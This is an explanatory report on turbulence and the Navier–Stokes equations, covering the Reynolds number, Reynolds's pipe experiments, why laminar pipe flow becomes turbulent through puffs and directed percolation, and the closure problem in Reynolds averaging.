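# Turbulence: Known Equations, Missing Theory, and the Comparison with Neural Network Training

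## What are the Navier–Stokes equations, and what is turbulence?

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid whose internal friction is too weak to keep it orderly. Most rivers are turbulent, as are chimney smoke, the air behind a moving lorry and the water in a household pipe filling a bath. The opposite is laminar flow, in which neighbouring layers slide smoothly past one another with hardly any mixing. Water from a barely open kitchen tap is laminar and falls in a clear, smooth stream, but when the tap is fully open, it rushes out in what the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission calls "a cloudy turbulent column".

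The Navier–Stokes equations, named after the French engineer Claude-Louis Navier and the Cambridge mathematician George Gabriel Stokes, describe both smooth and turbulent flow. They apply Newton's second law to a viscous fluid, treating it as continuous matter rather than as molecules. The historian Darrigol (2002), in *Between Hydrodynamics and Elasticity Theory*, describes them as the accepted basis of all fluid mechanics, however unpredictable their solutions may be. Yet nobody has derived from them how turbulent flow behaves in general.

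### The equations term by term

For a fluid of constant density, a good approximation for water and for air moving well below the speed of sound, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, with three components, and p is the pressure. The density is ρ, and f is any outside force per unit of mass, such as gravity. The kinematic viscosity ν is the fluid's coefficient of friction μ divided by its density. The symbol ∇ denotes rates of change from place to place. The upper line holds separately for each direction, so there are four equations for the four unknowns at every point (three velocity components and the pressure). Fefferman (2022) calls the upper line "just Newton's law f = ma for a fluid element" in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official statement of the regularity problem (whether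 flows that start smooth stay smooth for all time).

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a parcel of fluid, which has two parts. The first, ∂u/∂t, is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point. The second, (u·∇)u, is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because the flow carries it to places where the velocity is different. When water flows steadily through the tapering nozzle of a garden hose, the velocity at each point stays the same, so ∂u/∂t is zero, but each parcel still accelerates as the nozzle narrows.

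The right-hand side contains the forces. The pressure term −(1/ρ)∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The viscous term ν∇²u pulls the velocity at each point towards the average velocity just around it, which smooths out differences. Stokes's example of this effect, which Darrigol quotes, was a stirred cup of tea coming to rest. The lower equation, ∇·u = 0, means that as much fluid enters any small volume as leaves it.

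Determining a flow from the equations also requires specifying what happens at its edges. Real fluids stick to solid walls, so their velocity there equals the wall's. Course notes from Purdue University call this the no-slip condition.

The mathematical difficulty comes from the transport term (u·∇)u, the only term in which the unknown velocity multiplies itself. In a linear equation, the sum of two solutions is also a solution, so mathematicians can build complicated motions from simple ones. Here, adding two flows u₁ and u₂ produces the extra terms (u₁·∇)u₂ and (u₂·∇)u₁, because each flow carries the other, and the sum is generally not a solution. The transport term also creates motion at new length scales. For example, if the velocity varies in one direction as sin kx, multiplying it by its own slope gives (k/2) sin 2kx, a ripple with half the original wavelength, which in turn produces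 shorter ripples.

Where the geometry makes the transport term vanish, the equations are easy. Bistafa (2024), in *200 Years of the Navier-Stokes Equation*, lists several such cases, among them steady flow along a straight round tube. Each parcel there keeps its distance r from the axis and never changes speed, so pressure has only friction to balance. With a tube of radius R and length ℓ, and a pressure drop Δp between its ends, the solution is a parabola, fastest in the middle and zero at the wall:

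u(r) = Δp (R² − r²) / 4μℓ

Adding up the flow over the cross-section gives a discharge of πΔpR⁴/8μℓ, so a tube twice as wide passes sixteen times as much fluid. The engineer Gotthilf Hagen and the physician Jean-Louis Poiseuille measured this fourth-power law in narrow tubes around 1840, two decades before anyone published a derivation.

Pressure brings a complication of its own, because the equations contain no rule for how p changes in time. It has to take whatever value keeps the density constant. To find that value, take the divergence (the net outflow from each point) of the upper equation. Since ∇·u is always zero, the ∂u/∂t term and the viscous term drop out, and so does a uniform force like gravity. What remains is

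∇²p = −ρ Σ (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ)(∂uⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of directions i and j. In a fluid without walls the solution is an integral over the whole of space:

p(x) = (ρ/4π) ∫ S(y)/|x − y| dy

with S standing for the sum above. The pressure at x thus depends on the velocity gradients at every other point y at the same instant, with a weight that falls off only as one over the distance. There is no delay in the formula. In a real fluid pressure signals travel at the speed of sound, and constant density amounts to treating that speed as infinite. For slow flows the error is small, but the consequence for theory is awkward: no region of the fluid is ever quite independent of the rest.

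### When the equations appeared

Leonhard Euler wrote down the equations for a frictionless fluid in 1755, but they led to absurd results. Jean le Rond d'Alembert showed that a steady stream of such a fluid exerts no net force on a symmetrical body in its path, whereas a real river pushes on anyone standing in it. Navier added friction to the equations in 1822.

Whether the equations are "nearly two centuries" old depends on whose derivation counts. In 2026, Navier's derivation of 1822 is 204 years old and Stokes's of 1845 is 181. Darrigol counts five separate derivations, with those of Augustin Cauchy (1823), Siméon Poisson (1829) and Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant (1837) coming between Navier's and Stokes's. Printing delays make the dating less clear. Bistafa reports that Navier read both his memoirs to the Paris academy on 18 March 1822, and that one appeared that year in a volume for 1821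 and the other in 1827 in a volume for 1823. Stokes read his paper in 1845, and it was printed in 1849. *Navier and Stokes meet Poincaré and Dulac* (2017) therefore has some basis for dating Navier's work to 1823, but its date of 1843 for Stokes is harder to defend, because the memoir Stokes wrote that year dealt with frictionless fluids.

The equations made little impression at first. They worked for slow, regular motion, such as flow around a pendulum or through a capillary tube, but were almost useless to engineers working on canals and water mains. By Darrigol's account, they stayed irrelevant to hydraulics until the 1880s. Physicists were still arguing over the no-slip condition in 1860.

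Stokes came to think that the Navier–Stokes equations hold generally and that turbulence begins when their smooth solutions become unstable, which Darrigol calls essentially the modern view. Bistafa holds instead that the equations in their original form do not apply to turbulent flow at all. This fairly describes what the people who first derived them could do with them, but it is hard to defend as a claim about the physics and hard to reconcile with Bistafa's own account of computer simulations that resolve every scale of turbulence.

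### The Reynolds number

The equations contain a density and a viscosity, and any particular flow adds a typical speed U and a typical length L. It looks as if one would have to study every combination. A change of units shows otherwise. Measure velocity in units of U, distance in units of L, time in units of L/U and pressure in units of ρU², and mark the new quantities with a dash. Both acceleration terms then carry the factor U²/L, as does the pressure term, while the viscous term carries νU/L². Leave out the outside force, divide through by U²/L, and the result is

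∂u′/∂t′ + (u′·∇′)u′ = −∇′p′ + (1/Re)∇′²u′, with Re = UL/ν

A single number, the Reynolds number Re, now represents everything specific to the fluid and the apparatus except the apparatus's shape. It measures how strongly inertia, the tendency of moving fluid to keep going, outweighs friction. It is named after Osborne Reynolds, who in 1883 reported experiments on how flow in pipes becomes turbulent.

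The three everyday flows below show how widely it ranges. Their speeds and lengths are round figures. The viscosities of water and air are Purdue's values for 20 °C. Honey's viscosity varies a lot from jar to jar, and the value used here comes from eFluids.

| Flow | Speed U | Length L | Kinematic viscosity ν | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey sliding off a spoon | 0.01 m/s | 0.01 m (thickness) | 10⁻³ m²/s | 0.1 |
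| Water from an open tap | 1 m/s | 0.01 m (width of spout) | 10⁻⁶ m²/s | 10,000 |
| Air over an airliner's wing at take-off | 80 m/s | 5 m (front to back) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s | about 27 million |

In honey, friction dominates and the flow is smooth. For pipes, eFluids puts the limit of laminar flow near Re = 2300, which water in a one-centimetre spout reaches at about 23 centimetres per second. Notes from Princeton University add that the exact value depends on small disturbances in the flow. The open tap is well past this limit. On the wing, the viscous term has a factor of only one in 27 million, but it cannot be neglected because the air sticks to the metal and has to go from rest to full speed within a thin layer. The velocity changes so steeply there that the term is significant even with a tiny coefficient.

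The table also shows that air's kinematic viscosity is fifteen times that of water. Water exerts more friction, but it is about 800 times as dense as air, so the same amount of friction slows it far less.

Two flows with the same shape, the same conditions at their edges and the same Re obey the same rescaled equation, so they behave alike once each is measured in its own units. Engineers call this dynamic similarity, and it is why tests on small models are useful. The Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska gives the example of a one-tenth-scale model car, which needs a wind ten times as fast as the real car's speed. For a car at 100 km/h that means 1,000 km/h, which is close to the speed of sound, where the assumption of constant density fails. American aeronautical researchers solved this with the Variable Density Tunnel, which matched full-scale Reynolds numbers by compressing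 the air, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. At ten times the normal density, the kinematic viscosity falls to a tenth, so the model needs only full-scale speed. This works because the friction coefficient μ of a gas hardly changes with density, as James Clerk Maxwell showed. Stokes had assumed that μ rises in proportion to density, in which case compressing the air would not have helped.

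A scale model can't always reproduce the full-size flow. A ship raises waves, so gravity matters as well as friction, and the model must match both Re and the Froude number, which compares the ship's speed with the waves' speed. In the same water, a tenth-scale hull must go about a third as fast as the real ship to match the Froude number, but ten times as fast to match Re, so no scale model can match both.

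### What observers mean by turbulence

People who work with turbulence tend to recognise it by several features, none of which is sufficient alone. The most obvious is that the flow is irregular in detail. A probe in the stream from an open tap records a velocity that fluctuates without ever repeating, and a second run with the same settings gives a different record.

The averages, however, are steady. Each time the tap runs for a minute, the mean speed, the pressure loss and the typical size of the fluctuations are nearly the same. Eighteenth-century engineers relied on this without a theory to explain it. Charles Bossut and Pierre Du Buat measured how strongly pipes and channels resisted the flow of water, and French and German engineers used their figures until the middle of the nineteenth century.

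Turbulent flow also contains eddies, swirling patches of fluid, of many sizes at once. In 1839, Jean-Victor Poncelet, a French military engineer, described how large eddies turn into smaller ones, and he understood this as one way a flow loses energy. Eddies mix whatever the fluid carries. In a still cup of coffee, milk would spread only by the random motion of its molecules. Small molecules diffuse at roughly 10⁻⁹ m²/s, so they would take about a month to cross five centimetres. Stirring mixes the milk in seconds because it folds milk and coffee into threads so thin that the molecules have almost no distance left to travel.

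Finally, turbulence turns kinetic energy into heat much faster than laminar flow at the same speed would. In laminar pipe flow, resistance grows in proportion to the speed. In turbulent flow, Bossut found that it grows as the square of the speed, and Du Buat found that it grows slightly more slowly than the square. Doubling the flow through a water main therefore takes nearly four times the pressure. In 1846, Saint-Venant explained the drag on solid bodies in a similar way. The more whirling a body leaves in its wake, the more energy the stream loses and the harder the stream pushes on the body. This also resolves d'Alembert's paradox.

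### Emergent behaviour

Here, "emergent" describes collective behaviour that known rules produce when carried out step by step, with nothing added, but that nobody can predict by a shorter argument. To learn what happens, one has to do the experiment or work through the rules case by case. Some philosophers reserve the word for properties that go beyond the underlying rules altogether, but this report does not use it that way.

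The flow of a steady stream past a cylinder, for example, changes with Re. When Re is below about 1, the fluid closes up smoothly behind the cylinder. Between roughly 10 and 30, a pair of vortices sits in the wake. Above about 40, the vortices break away from alternate sides and drift downstream in a regular double row, and at several hundred the wake begins to turn irregular. The same equation produces all of these flows, with only Re changed. The equation has no term for a vortex, and observers had drawn and photographed such wakes long before anyone could calculate one.

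Emergence in this sense depends partly on what people have worked out. The fourth-power law for narrow tubes is not emergent, because its derivation takes a few lines, although in 1840 Poiseuille had only his measurements to support it.

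## Why does smooth flow in a pipe become turbulent?

Flow through a straight pipe has no fixed Reynolds number (Re) at which it becomes turbulent, unlike the wake of a cylinder, which begins to shed vortices at nearly the same Re in every laboratory. With the average speed as U and the pipe's diameter as L, flow in ordinary pipes becomes turbulent somewhere above an Re of 2,000, but Avila, Barkley and Hof (2023), in *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, cite a 1961 experiment that kept the flow laminar up to 100,000. The parabolic laminar flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations at any speed, including speeds at which the flow in real pipes is nearly always turbulent.

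### Reynolds's two thresholds

Osborne Reynolds began his main experiments in Manchester in February 1880. As he reported in *An Experimental Investigation* (1883), a glass tube nearly five feet long and about an inch wide lay inside a six-foot tank of water. Water entered the tube through a trumpet-shaped mouth of varnished wood and left through an iron pipe that dropped seven feet to a valve. A smaller tube released a streak of dye in front of the mouth. On the first day, the water stood for four hours to come to rest before the run.

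At low speeds, the dye formed a straight thread along the whole tube. As Reynolds opened the valve further, the thread stayed straight until it suddenly broke up some way down the tube and filled the rest with colour. The colour looked like a uniform cloud to the naked eye, but the flash of an electric spark showed a mass of distinct curls.

Reynolds repeated the experiment with two narrower tubes. The table gives the speeds at which the dye broke up in water at 11 °C. The Reynolds numbers are based on a kinematic viscosity of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s, the value for water at that temperature.

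| Tube diameter | Speed at break-up | Re |
|---|---|---|
| 26.8 mm | 0.59 m/s | about 12,400 |
| 15.3 mm | 1.05 to 1.07 m/s | about 12,800 |
| 7.9 mm | 1.97 to 2.00 m/s | about 12,300 |

The speeds differ by a factor of more than three, but the Reynolds numbers are nearly the same. This result held only when the water in the tank was very still. When Reynolds put an open coil of wire in the tube, eddies appeared at less than half the previous speed. He had expected the eddies to start weak and strengthen as the speed rose, and their sudden force surprised him. He suggested that the flow was stable against small disturbances but unstable against larger ones. In the narrower tubes, the first eddies came in "flashes", patches two or three inches long that moved down the tube with undisturbed flow between them. At higher speeds the flashes became more frequent until they merged.

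Because the first threshold depended on how still the water was, Reynolds looked for a second one in water that was already disturbed. He connected lead pipes to the Manchester water main in a way that stirred the water thoroughly, let the flow settle over about ten feet, and measured the pressure loss over the next five. In both pipes the loss rose in proportion to speed, as it does in laminar flow, until Re reached about 2,000. At somewhat higher speeds it grew as the 1.722 power of the speed. Reynolds called this lower threshold the "real critical value". Below it, any disturbance should die out if the pipe is long enough.

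### The test with very small disturbances

Theorists approached the problem through linear stability analysis. They write the flow as the laminar flow U plus a disturbance u, and the rescaled equation becomes

∂u/∂t + (U·∇)u + (u·∇)U + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²u

If u is a thousandth of U, the last term on the left is roughly a thousandth of the two before it. Dropping it leaves a linear equation. Its basic solutions are patterns of fixed shape whose size changes in time as e^(σt), apart from any oscillation. If even one pattern has a positive growth rate σ, the laminar flow cannot last, because some trace of that pattern is always present. If every σ is negative, all sufficiently small disturbances eventually die out.

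Reynolds had observed an instability of this kind between two liquids. He half-filled a tube with carbon disulphide, topped it up with water and tilted it, so that the liquids slid past each other in opposite directions. When they reached a definite speed, tiny waves appeared between them, whether or not the liquids had been still beforehand. The waves grew gradually as the speed rose.

The first full success in explaining fluid instability mathematically came in 1923. Geoffrey Ingram Taylor wrote at the start of *Stability of a viscous liquid contained between two rotating cylinders* that all earlier attempts had failed. He studied the flow in the gap between two concentric cylinders. When only the inner cylinder turns, the fluid nearest to it moves fastest and tends to move outwards past the slower fluid around it. Lord Rayleigh had identified this centrifugal cause in 1916. Friction resists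 this outward motion, so the instability starts only above a certain speed. Taylor calculated that speed from the Navier–Stokes equations with the no-slip condition, then built the apparatus and saw the regular vortices he had predicted. Lamb, in his *Referee's report* on the paper, considered Taylor the first to both establish such a theory and confirm it by experiment.

For a pipe, the same method gives no threshold. Rayleigh, Kelvin, Lorentz, Sommerfeld and Heisenberg all studied the effect of very small disturbances without finding the cause of Reynolds's eddies. Avila, Barkley and Hof report that Álvaro Meseguer and Lloyd Trefethen computed the growth rates for pipe flow in 2003 and found them all negative, meaning that the disturbances decay, up to Re of ten million. Above that, the computer's rounding errors become a problem. Chen, Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Linear stability of pipe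 Poiseuille flow at high Reynolds number regime*, then proved that every small disturbance that repeats at regular intervals along the pipe decays once Re is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify how large, so there may be Reynolds numbers that neither the proof nor the computation covers. Together, though, they leave little doubt that an infinitely small disturbance never makes pipe flow turbulent.

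### How a decaying disturbance can first grow

A disturbance that eventually dies out can still grow a great deal first. In a pipe, the disturbance that grows most is a pair of weak vortices aligned with the flow. They carry slow fluid from the wall towards the middle and fast fluid from the middle towards the wall, creating long streaks of unusually slow and fast flow.

A two-line caricature shows why the streaks become so strong. Let v be the strength of the vortices and s that of the streaks. Friction weakens both at the rate 1/Re, while the vortices keep feeding the streaks:

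dv/dt = −v/Re, ds/dt = v − s/Re

If v starts at ε and the streaks s start at zero, the solution is v = εe^(−t/Re) and s = εte^(−t/Re). Both eventually decay to zero, but s first rises to a peak of εRe/e at t = Re. At Re = 2,000, that peak is more than 700 times the original disturbance. Avila, Barkley and Hof give the same proportionality for the full linear equation, where vortices of strength ε produce streaks of order εRe.

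If the streaks have to reach some fixed strength before the neglected term (u·∇)u becomes large enough to break them into turbulence, the disturbance needed to start turbulence should shrink as 1/Re. *Deterministic and stochastic aspects of the transition to turbulence* (2014) cites pipe experiments that found this scaling. The exact power is less certain, since Chen and colleagues cite experiments and computations that put it anywhere between 1/Re and 1/Re^1.5. In either case, the required disturbance shrinks as Re rises, which explains why stillness mattered so much to Reynolds. Under the 1/Re rule, the disturbance needed at Re = 13,000 is only about a sixth of that needed at Re = 2,000.

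### Turbulence as a sum of oscillations

Transient growth explains how turbulence starts but not why it is irregular. Lev Landau in 1944 and Eberhard Hopf in 1948 proposed that the irregularity builds up step by step. As Re rises, the steady flow becomes unstable and begins to oscillate. That oscillation then becomes unstable too, which adds a second frequency unrelated to the first, then a third, and so on. With enough frequencies, the motion never seems to repeat.

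David Ruelle and Floris Takens argued in 1971 that the sequence should stop early because the motion can become chaotic after a few frequencies. Chaotic motion follows an exact rule, but two nearly identical starting states soon develop quite differently. Breaking a velocity record down into frequencies gives its spectrum. Ruelle and Takens's account predicts that a broad continuous band should appear in the spectrum after the first few sharp lines, whereas Landau's predicts that the spectrum fills up one line at a time.

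In 1975 Jerry Gollub and Harry Swinney tested this in Taylor's apparatus, using laser light to measure the fluid's velocity between the cylinders as they turned the inner one faster. A few sharp frequencies appeared one after another, and then, at a well-defined speed, a broad band replaced them. Landau's long sequence of frequencies did not occur. The result was consistent with Ruelle and Takens's proposal, although a broad spectrum alone doesn't prove that only a few variables are involved.

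Neither sequence can begin this way in a pipe, because the laminar flow never starts to oscillate by itself. In *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, Avila, Moxey and colleagues (2011) argue that the decisive process is the spread of turbulence through space, rather than growing complexity in time.

### What else a pipe can contain

If laminar flow is stable at every Re, turbulence must come from solutions that do not branch off from it. In 2003 Holger Faisst and Bruno Eckhardt computed some of these solutions, travelling waves made of vortices and streaks that move down the pipe without changing shape. The waves solve the full equations exactly but are unstable, so a real flow can approach one but then drifts away. The following year Björn Hof and colleagues reported patterns in turbulent pipe flow that briefly resembled the computed waves. Viswanath (2008), in *The critical layer in pipe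 flow at high Reynolds number*, followed one family of waves up to Re = 75,000 and found that only two disturbances to these waves grew, both more slowly as Re rose.

These solutions suggest that a turbulent flow wanders, passing near one unstable solution after another without settling on any. *Streamwise-localized solutions at the onset of turbulence in pipe flow* (Avila, Mellibovsky and colleagues, 2013) describes this idea as a recent proposition borrowed from simpler chaotic systems. The same approach gives Reynolds's "disturbance of a certain magnitude" a more exact meaning. A boundary separates the flows that return to laminar from those that become turbulent, and a flow that starts exactly on it approaches an intermediate "edge state". *Edge State in Pipe Flow Experiments* (de Lozar, Mellibovsky and colleagues, 2012) confirmed in the laboratory that such a state exists.

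### Puffs that vanish and puffs that split

Researchers now call Reynolds's flashes puffs. A puff is a patch of turbulence whose energetic part is five to ten diameters long. It drifts down the pipe at about the average flow speed and keeps its size. The parabolic flow arriving from upstream sustains it. Just downstream of the puff, the velocity profile is too flat to sustain turbulence, and a second puff can start only after the profile has recovered over about 25 diameters. At Re = 2,100, a brief pulse through the wall reliably starts a puff, but a strong continuous jet leaves the downstream flow laminar because it flattens the profile everywhere.

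Near the threshold, a puff eventually does one of two things. It may suddenly vanish, or it may shed a patch of swirling fluid that travels far enough downstream to start a second puff. Neither event depends on the puff's age, just as the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next second does not depend on how long it has already existed. The probability that a puff has not yet split at time t is

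exp[−(t − t₀)/τ]

where t₀ is a short initial period and τ is the mean waiting time after it. An equation of the same form, with its own τ, describes how long puffs survive before vanishing.

This helps explain why the critical value was disputed for so long. Experimenters can observe a puff only until it reaches the end of the pipe. *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (Mukund and Hof, 2017) lists studies that concluded that puff lifetimes become infinite at Re = 1,750, 1,870 or 2,250. Later work with longer pipes and many more puffs found that lifetimes rise steeply with Re but stay finite, so the critical value can't be determined from lifetimes alone.

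Avila, Moxey and colleagues therefore measured splitting as well. Their glass pipe was 4 millimetres wide and 15 metres long, and they could keep Re within 5 of its target for up to 45 hours. A jet of water lasting about a hundredth of a second created a single puff near the inlet, and a pressure sensor downstream registered whether one puff arrived, or two, or none. They also ran computer simulations of the Navier–Stokes equations with two independent programs. With time measured in units of D/U (the time the water takes to move one diameter), the splitting data fit the formula

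τ = exp[exp(9.161 − 0.003115 Re)]

The next table gives values worked out from this formula, with the last column for water at 20 °C in a 4-millimetre pipe.

| Re | Mean time before a puff splits, in D/U | In the 4 mm pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 1,600 | 11 seconds |
| 2,200 | 23,000 | 3 minutes |
| 2,100 | 920,000 | 2 hours |
| 2,040 | 15 million | 34 hours |

Puff lifetimes, by contrast, increase with Re. *Relaminarization of turbulent puffs in pipe flow* (2025) gives a range from a few hundred D/U at Re = 1,720 to about 20 million at 2,040, where the waiting times for decay and splitting are roughly equal. Puffs vanish faster than they multiply below this threshold and more slowly above it. The fate of the whole population therefore changes at the threshold, even though individual puffs do not change abruptly.

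In the 4-millimetre pipe, 20 million D/U is almost two days, during which a puff would travel about 80 kilometres, but water passes through the actual pipe in half a minute. The measurement was possible only because a puff's chance of splitting doesn't depend on its age, so many short observations can replace one long one. According to the formula, a puff at Re = 2,040 has less than one chance in 4,000 of splitting before it leaves the pipe. For the lowest Reynolds numbers, the team recorded up to 60,000 events per data point.

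The comparison of waiting times treats each puff as isolated, but a puff that follows another too closely decays. Mukund and Hof tested whether this interaction shifts the threshold. Watching the puffs reach a steady balance would have required a pipe about 100 million diameters long, or 200 kilometres for their 2-millimetre tube. Instead, they recorded the sequence of puffs leaving a 16-metre pipe and triggered the same sequence at its entrance, repeating this many times. At Re = 2,020 all the turbulence eventually disappeared, and at 2,060 it persisted. The puffs formed clusters, but the threshold stayed close to 2,040.

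### Directed percolation

Epidemics and forest fires also either spread or die out. The simplest mathematical model of this kind is directed percolation, which Yves Pomeau linked to turbulence in the 1980s. The model consists of rows of sites, each row one time step later than the row above. Every site has two links to the next row, one down-left and one down-right, and each link is open with probability p. A site is active, representing turbulent flow, if an open link reaches it from an active site above. Otherwise it is inactive, representing laminar flow. Once a whole row is inactive, all later rows are too, just as laminar pipe flow stays laminar unless something disturbs it.

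A single active site dies out if both its links are closed, which has probability (1 − p)². It continues as one site with probability 2p(1 − p), and it splits into two with probability p².

| p | Dies out | Continues as one | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Splitting and dying balance at p = 0.5, which corresponds to the equal waiting times in the pipe. In the lattice, however, activity still dies out at this value. Two neighbouring active sites have four links between them but only three sites below, because they share the middle one. The expected number of active sites in the next row is

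p + p + [1 − (1 − p)²] = 4p − p²

For the pair to replace itself on average, this must equal 2, which requires p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Larger clusters lose even more through sharing. The true threshold is about 0.64, so at p = 0.6 activity eventually dies out, even though a lone site is more than twice as likely to split as to die. Such crowding makes little difference in the pipe, because the waiting times change so steeply with Re. Raising Re by one per cent, from 2,040 to 2,060, cuts the mean splitting time by nearly two-thirds.

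The model also makes a prediction that experiments can test. Just above the threshold p_c, the share of active sites rises from zero as (p − p_c)^β, with β about 0.28 when the rows are one-dimensional. Physicists expect the same exponent in any system where activity spreads and dies out in this general way.

Couette flow, in which fluid fills the gap between two walls that slide past each other, is easier to test than pipe flow because its critical point is more accessible. Like pipe flow, it is stable against very small disturbances. *The universality class of the transition to turbulence* (2015), an early version of work that Grégoire Lemoult and colleagues published in 2016, reports experiments and simulations in which the turbulent share of the flow rises continuously from zero, as directed percolation requires. Earlier work had suggested a sudden jump, which would have ruled out directed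 percolation, according to *Universal continuous transition to turbulence in a planar shear flow* (Chantry, Tuckerman and Barkley, 2017).

The evidence for pipes is less direct. Sipos and Goldenfeld (2011), in *Directed percolation describes lifetime and growth of turbulent puffs and slugs*, reproduced the steep rise of puff lifetimes by simulating percolation in a pipe-shaped lattice. *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2016) called the case for pipes "convincingly established". That was premature, because nobody had measured the exponents in a pipe, and *Mechanism for turbulence proliferation in subcritical flows* (2022) notes that the enormous times and lengths still prevented direct confirmation. In 2024 Lemoult and colleagues measured how pairs of puffs affect each other and put the measurements into a simplified model that they could run for much longer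 than any experiment. The model behaved as directed percolation near the threshold, and above it the puffs jammed together like cars in traffic. This is strong support, but the evidence closest to the threshold comes from the model.

The equations also allow transitions other than directed percolation. *Phase Transition to Turbulence via Moving Fronts* (2024) describes a simulation of Couette flow that suppresses the slanting bands in which turbulence normally appears. Without them, turbulence spread as a continuous region with advancing edges and died when laminar gaps opened inside it, which is a simpler type of transition. Directed percolation therefore results from the way turbulence gathers into separate patches, and learning how it does so requires observing or simulating each flow.

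### What decides when a puff splits

Percolation explains why a threshold exists and why the flow is slow to reach balance near it, but it does not predict the threshold's value of 2,040. That value comes from counting how often puffs vanish and split, in water experiments or in simulations.

Models simpler than the full equations explain part of the transition. Dwight Barkley's model tracks two quantities at each point along the pipe, the intensity of the turbulence and the state of the average flow. *Turbulent puffs in transitional pulsatile pipe flow at moderate pulsation amplitudes* (2025) reports that the model reproduces the speeds at which the edges of turbulent patches move, both for puffs and for slugs, the growing patches that replace puffs above Re of about 2,250. But the model's variables have arbitrary units, so researchers have to match them to a real pipe.

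*The Onset of Metastable Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2025) uses more than 14,000 simulations at Re up to 1,980 to identify a second, lower critical value of Re. Below this value, a puff has no lasting state to settle into and dies in a largely predictable way. Just below it, the puff lingers before dying, and the equation dx/dt = δ + x² illustrates why. If δ is positive, x never comes to rest, but it moves slowly near zero and takes a time π/√δ to pass through, so the delay grows as δ approaches zero. The puffs' mean lifetimes follow a similar square-root law as Re approaches the critical value from below. Above the critical value, a lasting state exists, and a puff dies only when its own random fluctuations push it out of that state.

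Splitting is harder to explain. The 2022 paper on turbulence proliferation proposed what it called the first general mechanism, but the 2025 study of pulsating flow still called the exact mechanisms of decay, splitting and growth unclear. *An Optimal Seed Reveals the Dynamical Route to Spontaneous Splitting of Turbulent Puffs* (2026) finds that the smallest disturbance that makes one puff become two is a strong bend in the velocity profile, and that the energy it needs follows a power law in Re. This result does not establish how often a puff produces such a bend by itself, and the constants 9.161 and 0.003115 in the formula for splitting times are still fitted to puff counts.

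## Why can the equations not simply be averaged?

An engineer sizing a water main needs to know the average flow and the average pressure loss, not when a particular puff will split. Averaging the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't give equations that can be solved directly for these averages, because the velocity multiplies itself in the transport term (u·∇)u, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

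### A toy equation

The same difficulty arises in a much simpler equation, du/dt = −u². Suppose that many runs start from different values of u, and let angle brackets denote the average over all of them. Averaging both sides gives

d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u²⟩

The mean square on the right is a new unknown. To get an equation for it, multiply the original equation by 2u, which gives d(u²)/dt = −2u³, and average again:

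d⟨u²⟩/dt = −2⟨u³⟩

Now the mean cube is unknown. In general d⟨uⁿ⟩/dt = −n⟨uⁿ⁺¹⟩, so the equation for each average contains the next higher one. The first N equations therefore contain N + 1 unknown averages, a difficulty called the closure problem.

Each single run has the exact solution u = u₀/(1 + u₀t), which makes it possible to check how much the missing information matters.

| Starting values | Mean at start | Mean square at start | Mean at t = 1 |
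|---|---|---|---|
| All runs at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Half at 0.5, half at 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| Half at 0, half at 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

An equation containing only the mean would have to give the same answer in all three cases.

Linear equations do not have this problem. Averaging du/dt = −u gives d⟨u⟩/dt = −⟨u⟩, which is closed because it contains only the average. Averaged nonlinear equations can also close if the fluctuations become negligible, as in one description of how very wide neural networks train, but the fluctuations in a turbulent flow are far too large to neglect.

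### Reynolds's averaged equations

Twelve years after his pipe experiments, Reynolds, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Incompressible Viscous Fluids* (1895), split the velocity into a mean and a fluctuation. In modern notation, with i standing for any of the three directions,

uᵢ = Uᵢ + uᵢ′, where Uᵢ = ⟨uᵢ⟩ and ⟨uᵢ′⟩ = 0

Averaging ∇·u = 0 gives ∇·U = 0, and subtracting this from the original gives ∇·u′ = 0, so the mean flow and the fluctuations each conserve volume. The condition ∇·u = 0 also makes it possible to write the transport term as Σⱼ ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ. Multiplying out the product inside it gives four terms:

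uᵢuⱼ = UᵢUⱼ + Uᵢuⱼ′ + uᵢ′Uⱼ + uᵢ′uⱼ′

The two middle terms average to zero, because each is a mean multiplied by a single fluctuation. The last one generally does not:

⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩ = UᵢUⱼ + ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩

Every other term in the equation is linear, so averaging only replaces u with U and p with its mean P. Without an outside force, the result is

∂Uᵢ/∂t + Σⱼ Uⱼ ∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂xᵢ + ν∇²Uᵢ − Σⱼ ∂⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩/∂xⱼ

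This is the original equation with one extra term. The quantity −ρ⟨uᵢ′uⱼ′⟩ is the Reynolds stress, the average momentum that the fluctuations carry. In a pipe, fluid moving towards the wall tends to be faster than its surroundings because it comes from the faster middle, while fluid moving away from the wall tends to be slower. Both motions transfer momentum to the wall, as friction would. For water flowing at 1 m/s through a 10-centimetre pipe, the Reynolds stress halfway to the wall is roughly 200 times the viscous stress.

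There are nine combinations of i and j, but swapping i and j changes nothing, so only six are distinct. Reynolds's four equations therefore contain ten unknowns.

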